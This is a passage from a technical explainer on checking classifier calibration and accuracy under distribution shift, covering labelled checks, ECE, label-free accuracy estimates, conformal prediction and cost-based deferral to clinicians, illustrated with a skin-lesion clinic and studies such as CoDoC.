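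The example simplifies one by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They prove that even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs isn't enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs, without a further assumption that fixes the probability of each label given each new input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

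Most methods for estimating performance without current labels assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). One of them, importance weighting, weights each old labelled case by how common such cases are now relative to before. In the example, a vendor's photograph with a patch gets a weight of 0.27/0.55, or 0.49, and one without a patch gets 0.73/0.45, or 1.62. The weighted error rate is 13%, which is correct under covariate shift and six points too low under label shift.

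Importance weighting also requires the old data to include every kind of input the clinic now sees, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a calibration method that doesn't need to match the old and new inputs so closely, but the method still assumes that the label probabilities for a given input haven't changed.

Outside information can sometimes rule out one explanation. Melanomas would make up 30% of the clinic's cases under covariate shift and 10% under label shift, so its pathology records might be enough to choose between the two. They wouldn't rule out a third explanation, such as a new camera that makes harmless moles look darker.

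### A small labelled check

A modest number of labels replaces most of these assumptions.

1. Draw a random sample of the cases the clinic actually receives. Cases that doctors chose to review won't do, because doctors tend to choose the doubtful ones.
2. Have specialists label the sample without seeing the classifier's diagnosis or its confidence score.
3. Sort the cases into bands by confidence, and plot each band's accuracy against its mean confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.
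4. If the points are clearly off the diagonal, fit a correction.
5. Test the corrected scores on labelled cases that played no part in the fitting.

The correction can be a temperature or another monotone map, which changes the scores without reversing their order. Platt scaling replaces a score's log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), with a · log(s/(1 − s)) + b. The b term can shift every score up or down, which a temperature can't do. Beta calibration fits three parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function whose number of steps depends on the data. With a few hundred labels, a map with one or two parameters is usually safer, because a step function can fit the noise in a small sample.

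Step 5 is necessary because a flexible map always looks well calibrated on the cases used to fit it. Isotonic regression sets each step of its staircase to the average accuracy of the cases in that step, so the calibration error on those cases is zero by construction.

Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, followed much the same procedure at Basware, a Finnish company whose software processes invoices. The base model is a committee of six networks that locate fields such as the total and the tax. A companion uses their internal maps of the page to predict whether all five important fields are right. Kivimäki and colleagues split about 240,000 invoices with known answers into 80% for training the companion's two stages, 10% for fitting a beta calibration map and 10% for testing.

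The company could then process 73.2% of the test invoices automatically instead of 65.6%, with no increase in the error rate. AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.911, and this gain must come from the companion, since a monotone map doesn't change the ranking. The example doesn't show how few labels are enough, because the map alone used about 24,000. The data also included only single-page invoices with known templates, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar layouts.

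### How many labels the check needs

If the true accuracy in a confidence band is p and the clinic labels n cases from it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

| Labels in the band | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 900 | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

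A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with 100 labels, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from 84% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to a third of its width takes nine times as many labels.

These numbers apply to each band separately. To get 100 labels in each of five bands, the clinic needs 500 labels if it samples by band. A simple random sample would have to be larger. If only 5% of cases fall into the lowest band, the clinic would need 2,000 labels to expect 100 there. When the clinic samples by band, it has to weight each band by its share of all cases before it fits a correction or calculates an overall error rate.

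If labels are very scarce, they are most useful in the confidence band that a decision depends on. Suppose the clinic acts without review on cases with a stated confidence of about 95%, but the true accuracy on those cases is 90%. The clinic needs just under 200 labels in that band for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if 100 labelled cases are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

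Fitting a correction takes fewer labels than checking it, because fitting a single temperature uses the cases in every band. In the tests of Thermometer, ordinary temperature scaling needed about thirty labelled questions to match it. But thirty labels in one band leave a standard error of more than five points, so a team with only thirty labels can improve its calibration but can't tell how good the result is.

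### How ECE can mislead

Even with labels, a team has to summarise the gaps between confidence and accuracy, usually with expected calibration error (ECE). Its value depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of methods for correcting a trained model's probabilities, describes comparisons based on ECE as unreliable for reasons like this and uses proper scoring rules instead.

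The Brier score, the squared penalty in RLCR's reward, is one such rule. It doesn't need bins, and its average over a set of cases divides into two parts. If w_s is the share of cases with score s, and a_s is their accuracy, then

Brier score = Σ_s w_s (s − a_s)² + Σ_s w_s a_s (1 − a_s)

The first part is calibration error, and the second is refinement error, which remains when the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. For the earlier classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a constant score of 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.09. All of this is refinement error, and no correction to the score can reduce it. Scoring every correct answer 0.99 and every error 0.95 also gives a Brier score of 0.09, but all of it is calibration error, which a monotone map could remove. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures so that a constant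 score doesn't look good just because it matches the average accuracy.

Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of about 90% on every case, and ECE is calculated with ten bins of equal size. The true ECE is zero, but the measured value averages 0.07 with 100 labelled cases and 0.024 with 1,000. A team can estimate this effect by randomly simulating whether each prediction is correct, using its stated confidence as the probability, then calculating ECE with the same bins and repeating the process many times. A measured ECE within the simulated range is not evidence of poor calibration.

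Averaging over patients can also hide large errors. Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of 90% to a group of photographs, four fifths of which show pale skin and the rest dark skin. If it is right on 95% of the photographs of pale skin and 70% of those of dark skin, its overall accuracy is 90%, so ECE is zero even though the classifier is overconfident by 20 points for patients with dark skin. A random sample of 100 photographs would include only about 20 of dark skin, and the accuracy estimated from them would have a standard error of about 10 points. The clinic should therefore sample and check important subgroups separately.

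### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to avoid new labels, but most estimate only overall accuracy. A correct estimate would help a clinic notice that its classifier has become worse. It wouldn't show whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

#### Artificially noisy data

Blurring a photograph doesn't change the diagnosis, so a team can blur its labelled photographs to get labelled examples of poor ones. The Dirichlet companion's stopping rule uses noisy copies in a similar way. A team can also measure how accuracy falls with confidence on such copies, then use that relationship to estimate accuracy on new photographs. This works only if the real change resembles the artificial one.

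Garg and colleagues tested this idea with a method called difference of confidences, which assumes that accuracy drops by as much as average confidence does. They used labelled images with artificial corruptions and other shifts to correct the assumed relationship between the two drops, then applied the corrected method to new subpopulations, such as varieties of an animal missing from the training set. The correction reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 24 to 13 percentage points, but an estimate that is 13 points off is still of little use to a clinic.

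#### Disagreement between training runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting weights. The share of unlabelled test images on which the two networks disagreed was close to the error rate of either one. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, the networks had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

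The result is surprising because two networks with the same error rate could disagree on anything from no images, if they made identical errors, to twice as many images as each gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated. For two classes the proof is short. Consider the photographs that a share q of the networks call melanoma. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a photograph with probability

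q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these photographs really are melanomas, and a share 1 − q of the networks get each of those wrong. The other 1 − q are moles, which a share q of the networks get wrong. The average error rate is again 2q(1 − q).

With q = 0.9, both rates are 18%. But if only 70% of these photographs are melanomas, the error rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%, while disagreement is still 18% because the networks' votes haven't changed.

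Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Checking that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error rate directly. They also show that average disagreement equals the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict, so disagreement between training runs is another measure of the model's confidence, not independent evidence. After seeing a draft of the objection, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the need for labels to the final version of their paper.

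Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on images like those it was trained on, and was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The method is therefore least reliable where a warning would matter most. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge that error rates still rose almost in line with disagreement, a pattern that the calibration measures don't explain.

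Jiang and colleagues had also tried the method on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error rate for most combinations of training and test style. The method failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

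The clinic couldn't use this method itself because it requires a second training run on the vendor's data. Training the companion twice would at best let the clinic estimate the companion's own error rate.

#### A confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues propose a simpler method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses old labelled cases to set a confidence threshold so that the share of those cases scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. The share of new cases scoring below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for the new cases. Suppose the classifier made 100 errors on 1,000 of the vendor's photographs, and 100 of the 1,000 had a confidence below 0.62. If 180 of the clinic's next 1,000 photographs score below 0.62, the method estimates an error rate of 18%. The photographs below the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong, because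 only the totals have to match.

The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. ATC uses entropy as its score here. The first method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy.

| Change in the data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
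| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, images from other sources | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subpopulations | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but all three methods became much less accurate on new subpopulations. A clinic with a new type of patient is in a similar position. Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which ATC provably works when a misleading feature becomes more or less reliable, but overestimates accuracy when the values of the informative feature shrink to a narrower range.

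Newer methods mostly improve the signal but don't remove the basic limit. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class, because a single correction can be wrong for a rare disease even if it is right for common ones. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) presents a method that combines the base model's predictions with those of a broadly trained second model and generally beats earlier methods. The paper also warns that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong.

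The clinic can still use these estimates to decide when to label more cases. A sudden fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to run a new labelled check. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because what a patch indicates could change while the photographs look the same.

### Calibration when the data change

A correction that works on the vendor's photographs may not work in the clinic. In Hekler and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, corrections such as temperature scaling clearly helped newer image models under mild corruption, but the benefit shrank quickly as the corruption increased, and correction could make calibration worse, as it did for the EVA model. Results were also mixed without artificial corruption. On the newer photographs of ImageNet V2, correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration considerably but raised ECE in other cases. More flexible maps also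 lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew, which is another reason to prefer a simple map.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that corrections held up better under shift when the calibration data included images from unrelated classes. For networks trained from scratch, adding about one such image for every ten ordinary calibration images usually gave a good compromise between familiar and shifted data. After correction, no special training loss consistently beat the usual one. A clinic could therefore get some protection in advance by adding unrelated photographs, which need no diagnosis, but it would still have to check the result on its own cases.

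#### Harder questions

A change in question difficulty is enough to upset a language model's calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions, with the main analyses preregistered. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, while all but the smallest model were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

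Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts the age at death. It then states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

When the prediction had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not by enough. Subtracting the overall nine points of overconfidence from every confidence estimate would leave the models about 16 points overconfident on the hardest questions and increase their underconfidence on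 the easiest from 11.5 points to 20.5.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others, and the correlation between stated and actual probabilities was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models to predict their own success at tasks. On tasks with many steps, reasoning models did no better than the others or did worse, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. A question about life expectancy has a well-defined probability that a model can work out, which may explain the difference.

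Michael and colleagues attribute the effect of difficulty to noise. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This explanation isn't specific to language models or to stated confidence, so a companion's scores may follow the same pattern. A clinic that starts to receive harder cases should expect overconfidence even if its last calibration check went well.

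#### Different models and prompts

A correction for one language model also transfers poorly to another. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for twelve models on a standard set of tasks. The average difference ranged from 2.5 points of underconfidence for a Claude model to 41 points of overconfidence for a small Qwen model. If the vendor replaces its model, the clinic needs to check calibration again.

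Conversation format also affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score reduced overconfidence without retraining. A labelled check therefore has to use the same prompts and conversation format as the clinic's working system.

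### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a set of possible answers instead of a corrected confidence score. The set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%.

1. Take 99 labelled photographs that the classifier didn't train on. For each, calculate 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis.
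2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives melanoma 0.50, mole 0.40 and the other diagnoses 0.10 in total, the set contains melanoma and mole.

The guarantee assumes that the new photograph is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. The value for the new photograph's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee but needs larger sets, as Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *PCS-UQ*.

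The 90% is an average over new photographs and over possible samples of 99 labelled ones. For any one sample, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about three points, the same uncertainty as in a labelled check with 100 cases. Stricter guarantees need more labels, and with fewer than 99 labelled photographs, the only way to guarantee 99% is to include every diagnosis.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or group separately. If four fifths of patients have pale skin, sets that contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them and for 70% of patients with dark skin still meet the 90% target. Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on 17 regression datasets and found that standard conformal methods often fell short of their target in subgroups. Their own method retrains several models on resampled data and widens each prediction interval in proportion to how much the models'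 predictions differ. Its results were more consistent across subgroups, but retraining large networks takes a lot of compute, so they also offer less demanding versions that use dropout or add noise to the weights.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because photographs from a new camera are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal methods to decide which of a model's labels people can accept without review. It offers no guarantee under shift. In a test on ImageNet photographs with altered brightness, the error rate among accepted labels changed little, but the method accepted fewer of the correct labels. Changing the brightness leaves the objects in a photograph intact, so the clinic can't expect the same result for a disease missing from its labelled photographs.

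## Deciding when to defer

Once the clinic has a confidence score for each photograph, it still has to decide which ones a doctor should see. If the score is a calibrated probability and the clinic can quantify how bad a mistake is relative to the use of a doctor's time, a short calculation gives the score below which a photograph should go to a doctor.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let s be the chance that the classifier's diagnosis is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis, c the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. The expected cost of each choice is

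accept: (1 − s) · L

review: c + e · L

Review is cheaper when (1 − s)L is greater than c + eL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule: defer when

s < 1 − e − c/L

Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains that Chow's version assumes whoever receives the case is always right, so e is zero.

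Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 100 units to a wrong diagnosis and 4 units to a review, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. A review then has an expected loss of 4 + 5 = 9 units, so the threshold for accepting a diagnosis without review is 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. If a diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of 5 units, and the clinic should accept it. At 85%, the expected loss is 15 units, and the clinic should defer. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold because review then removes fewer errors. With a reviewer error rate of 15%, the threshold would be 0.81.

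A single price for all errors is often unrealistic, since missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Suppose these are the only two diagnoses, a missed melanoma costs 500 units, an unnecessary removal costs 20, and the reviewer gets 5% of each wrong. If the chance of melanoma is p, a review costs

4 + 0.05 · 500p + 0.05 · 20(1 − p) = 5 + 24p

Accepting a diagnosis of "mole" costs 500p, which is more than a review costs when p is above about 0.01. The clinic should therefore review every "mole" diagnosis with a confidence below about 0.99. Accepting "melanoma" costs 20(1 − p), which is at most 10 units when the classifier gives melanoma the higher probability. A review would then cost at least 17 units, so the clinic should accept every "melanoma" diagnosis. Using one threshold for both diagnoses would waste doctors' time or miss melanomas.

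### What miscalibration costs

If every wrong diagnosis costs 100 units and a review costs 9, the clinic should accept diagnoses above a threshold of 0.91. When a photograph has a score of 0.95 but a true chance of 0.88, the clinic accepts the diagnosis at an expected cost of 12 units, rather than the 5 implied by the score. A review would have cost 3 units less, so over 1,000 such photographs the clinic can expect to lose 3,000 units, the cost of 30 wrong diagnoses. Underconfidence also raises costs, because with a score of 0.88 and a true chance of 0.95, the clinic spends 9 units on a review when accepting the diagnosis would have had an expected cost of 5.

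Miscalibration does harm here only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. A score of 0.99 is badly off if the true chance is 0.93, but the clinic is still right to accept the case because both values are above the threshold.

### Fixing a review budget or an error rate

The clinic may trust only the ranking, or be unable to quantify how bad a wrong diagnosis is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad either a mistake or a handover is.

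One alternative is to fix the number of reviews and send doctors the lowest-scoring cases. This still implies a trade-off between errors and reviews. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, minimising errors with a cap on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to minimising errors plus some fixed penalty for each review. The number of reviews can also be set too high. If the classifier is right 97% of the time on the last few cases in the queue and the doctor is right 95% of the time, reviewing those cases adds errors.

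The clinic can instead set a target error rate for the diagnoses it accepts, then accept as many as the target allows. A risk-coverage curve shows how many that is. Coverage is the share of cases the clinic accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, the clinic lowers the threshold step by step and plots risk against coverage. For 1,000 labelled photographs, 100 of them misdiagnosed, the curve might include these points.

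| Cases accepted, highest scores first | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk | Error rate among the cases just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 700 | 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 900 | 90% | 45 | 5.0% | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 55.0% |

A companion that ranks errors better lowers the curve on the way, but the curve always ends at the classifier's overall error rate.

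With an error target of 5%, the clinic could accept 900 cases. But 31 of the last 200 would be wrong, and at the earlier prices each of those 200 costs an average of 15.5 units to accept and only 9 to review. The target limits only the average error rate over all accepted cases, so the clinic can meet it and still accept many cases that are worth reviewing. The cost rule avoids this because it is applied to each case separately.

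### A guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gives 2% risk on one labelled sample may give a higher risk on new cases, because the clinic chose it for its results on that sample, which were partly due to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with the following procedure.

1. Take m labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on, and sort them by score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
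3. Find the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely, by solving Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ′.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat about log₂ m times.

The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The procedure sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of thresholds it tries, because each threshold is another chance for the true error rate to exceed the bound.

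The score doesn't have to be calibrated, and a companion model can supply it. If the score ranks cases poorly, the bound still holds, but the clinic accepts fewer cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with the softmax probability as the score and δ set to 0.001. They used about 5,000 labelled images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Target | Coverage on new images | Error rate on new images |
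|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

The choice of score made a large difference on ImageNet. At 60% coverage with VGG-16, the softmax probability gave a 10% error rate, while the variance from Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20%.

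The thresholds worked on new images, but the reported bounds seem too low. In the first row of the table, the network made 31 errors on the 3,911 labelled images it accepted. The paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for that result, not the reported 0.99%. A clinic should therefore compute the bound itself before promising a 1% error rate.

The number of labels the clinic needs depends on how strict the guarantee is. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold, chosen in advance, keeps the error rate below 2%, the clinic needs 149 accepted cases without an error, or about 600 with six errors. With δ at 0.001 and 13 candidate thresholds, it needs 469 accepted cases without an error. These counts don't include labelled cases below the threshold.

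*Learn then Test* (2021) later gave the same kind of guarantee. It tests a threshold with a binomial p-value, again counting only the cases that pass it. Like conformal prediction, both methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

### Whether the recipient would do better

The cost rule used one error rate for the reviewer, but reviewers also find some cases harder than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule compares the two on each case. It defers case x when

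P(recipient is right on x) − P(base model is right on x) > cost of deferring

Here the cost is measured relative to the cost of an error, so it corresponds to c/L. The threshold is the same as the earlier one, except that the reviewer's error rate now depends on the case. The table applies it to three photographs, again with L = 100 and c = 4.

| Photograph | Classifier right | Doctor right | Cost of accepting | Cost of review |
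|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, badly blurred | 0.60 | 0.62 | 40 | 42 |
| B, rare disease | 0.60 | 0.95 | 40 | 9 |
| C, unusual mole | 0.85 | 0.99 | 15 | 5 |

If the doctor has time for two reviews, a rule based on the classifier's confidence picks photographs A and B, for a total cost of 66 units. Reviewing B and C instead lowers the total to 54. Photograph A is blurred and has high data uncertainty, so a doctor looking at it can do little better than the classifier, and the clinic should take a new photograph.

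The classifier's confidence alone is enough to decide when to defer if the gain from deferring rises as confidence falls. This is true, for example, when the recipient is equally accurate on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which confidence alone can fail, and tested each with a small image classifier that could defer to a larger one.

- **Specialist recipients.** The larger network had seen every ImageNet photograph of dogs but as few as 2% of the others. Deferral by confidence sent it many photographs of other things, on which it was often worse than the small network.
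- **Noisy labels.** The labels for up to 25 of CIFAR-100's classes were random. Both networks could only guess on these classes, so deferring them used up computation for nothing.
- **Distribution shift.** Most classes had few training images but were as common as the others in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, which the small one's confidence didn't reflect.

When the larger network had trained on all of ImageNet, confidence did about as well as the more elaborate rules. A clinic whose doctors are about equally good at all seven diagnoses can probably use confidence alone.

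### Learning to defer

A deferral rule can also learn where the recipient does better than the model. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to two earlier papers. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed making a classifier's decisions more accurate and fairer by selectively deferring to a human decision maker. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a loss function for training one model that both predicts and defers. Their loss is statistically consistent, meaning that minimising it with enough data leads to the best possible rule.

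One way to build such a model is to add "defer" as an eighth option beside the seven diagnoses. Training rewards the model for deferring whenever the doctor's recorded diagnosis was right. The model can then concentrate on cases that doctors find hard and leave the rest to them.

The clinic can't retrain the vendor's classifier, but it can fit a deferral rule afterwards. Jitkrittum and colleagues do this with a small network g that reads only the first model's probabilities. In one version, its target for each labelled case is

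z = [recipient is right] − [base model is right]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The target is 1 if only the recipient is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared error, so g(x) estimates the average gain from deferring cases like x. The system defers when g(x) exceeds the cost. This network is a companion model, but it predicts how much deferring would help instead of whether the base model is right.

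In the three difficult situations, learned rules were more accurate than confidence when both deferred the same share of cases. But learned rules need more data. For every labelled case, the clinic must know what the doctor would have said. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the doctor 95%, and their errors are independent, only about 140 of 1,000 cases have a nonzero target.

Overfitting is a risk even with a tiny network. When the larger model had seen 8% of the photographs without dogs, its advantage was harder to predict, and a rule with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units fitted the training cases well but failed on new ones. Learned rules also can't improve on confidence if nothing in the first model's output indicates where the model receiving the deferred cases will fail.

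### Passing cases from a small model to a large one

In those experiments, the deferred cases went to a second network. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a model that uses little compute answers first and passes only the cases it defers to a model that uses more.

In *Predicting on the Edge*, Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied cascades of T5 language models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, using the small model's uncertainty to decide which cases went to a larger one. They fine-tuned each size ten times on each of six tasks, including rating reviews, detecting toxic comments and translating from English to German.

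On one task, the smallest model was 93% accurate. Deferring the 10% of cases where its confidence was lowest raised accuracy to 95%, and deferring half of all cases raised it to slightly over 96%, about the same as using the 3-billion-parameter model for everything. On toxic comments, deferring 15% of cases beat the largest model. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, that cascade needs about 17% as much computation as the largest model alone, with 15% for the deferred cases and 2% for the small model. In translation, deferring 35% of cases gave a score of 25 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations, compared with 24 for the largest model alone.

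A cascade can beat its larger model because the larger model isn't better on every input. Larger models outperformed the small model mostly on the cases where the small model was most uncertain. On topic classification, they had no advantage until the small model's accuracy fell below about 75%. On some tasks, they were slightly worse where the small model was confident. Narayan and colleagues suggest overfitting as a reason, since fitting a few mislabelled examples may distort a large model's decisions, while a small model doesn't fit those examples. Cascades were more likely to beat the larger model when the two models had similar accuracy but often disagreed.

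For choosing which cases to pass on, the small model's own uncertainty worked better than the average uncertainty of nine retrained copies. Measuring how often its answer differed from the copies' answers worked better still on the topic and product-review tasks, but made little difference on the others. This measure would require running several small models on every case, which would reduce the savings.

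All of these models are small by current standards, and newer language models may share more of their errors, which would leave less to gain from a cascade. Confidence-based routing also misses errors that a language model repeats with confidence, and so does Xue and colleagues' 2025 method. Under Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule, a cascade should defer the questions that the second model is more likely than the first to get right, which may include some that the first model answers the same way every time.

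A cascade can save more computation if it decides whether to defer before the first model writes an answer. Semantic entropy probes that use only the question could help make that decision. A team would still have to check, on labelled questions, that the larger model does better than the first model on the questions the probe selects.

### Choosing between a medical AI and clinicians

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) applies a learned deferral rule to medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces it for diagnostic systems that a hospital can't modify. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic system's confidence score to decide whether to accept the system's prediction or pass the image to clinicians.

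Fitting the rule requires the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC divides the cases into four groups by whether the disease was present and whether the clinicians diagnosed it, then estimates how the scores are distributed in each group. It uses these distributions to calculate whether the clinicians or the AI would do better at each possible score. The hospital sets the relative importance of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared).

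CoDoC smooths the four distributions because diseased patients are rare. With few cases, many thresholds fit the past data equally well, and a simple search picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. Smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases but made no difference when there was plenty of data.

#### Breast cancer and tuberculosis

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on mammograms from New York and on chest X-rays from Dhaka. The task for the X-rays was to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

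| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| England, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| New York, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Dhaka, third AI system | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Dhaka, fifth AI system | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

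When it deferred to double reading, CoDoC was slightly better than the readers on both measures and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about a fifth, although the abstract gives 25%.

The hospital could also set CoDoC to find more cancers. With that setting, deferring to one reader raised sensitivity from the AI's 64.9% to 72.6%, but specificity fell from 93.9% to 91.8%. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the specificity as "non-inferior" because their test allows a drop of up to five points. In this population, the change means about one more cancer found and about 21 more false alarms per 1,000 women. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The New York result is also less certain than it looks, because the test set contained only about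 30 cancers.

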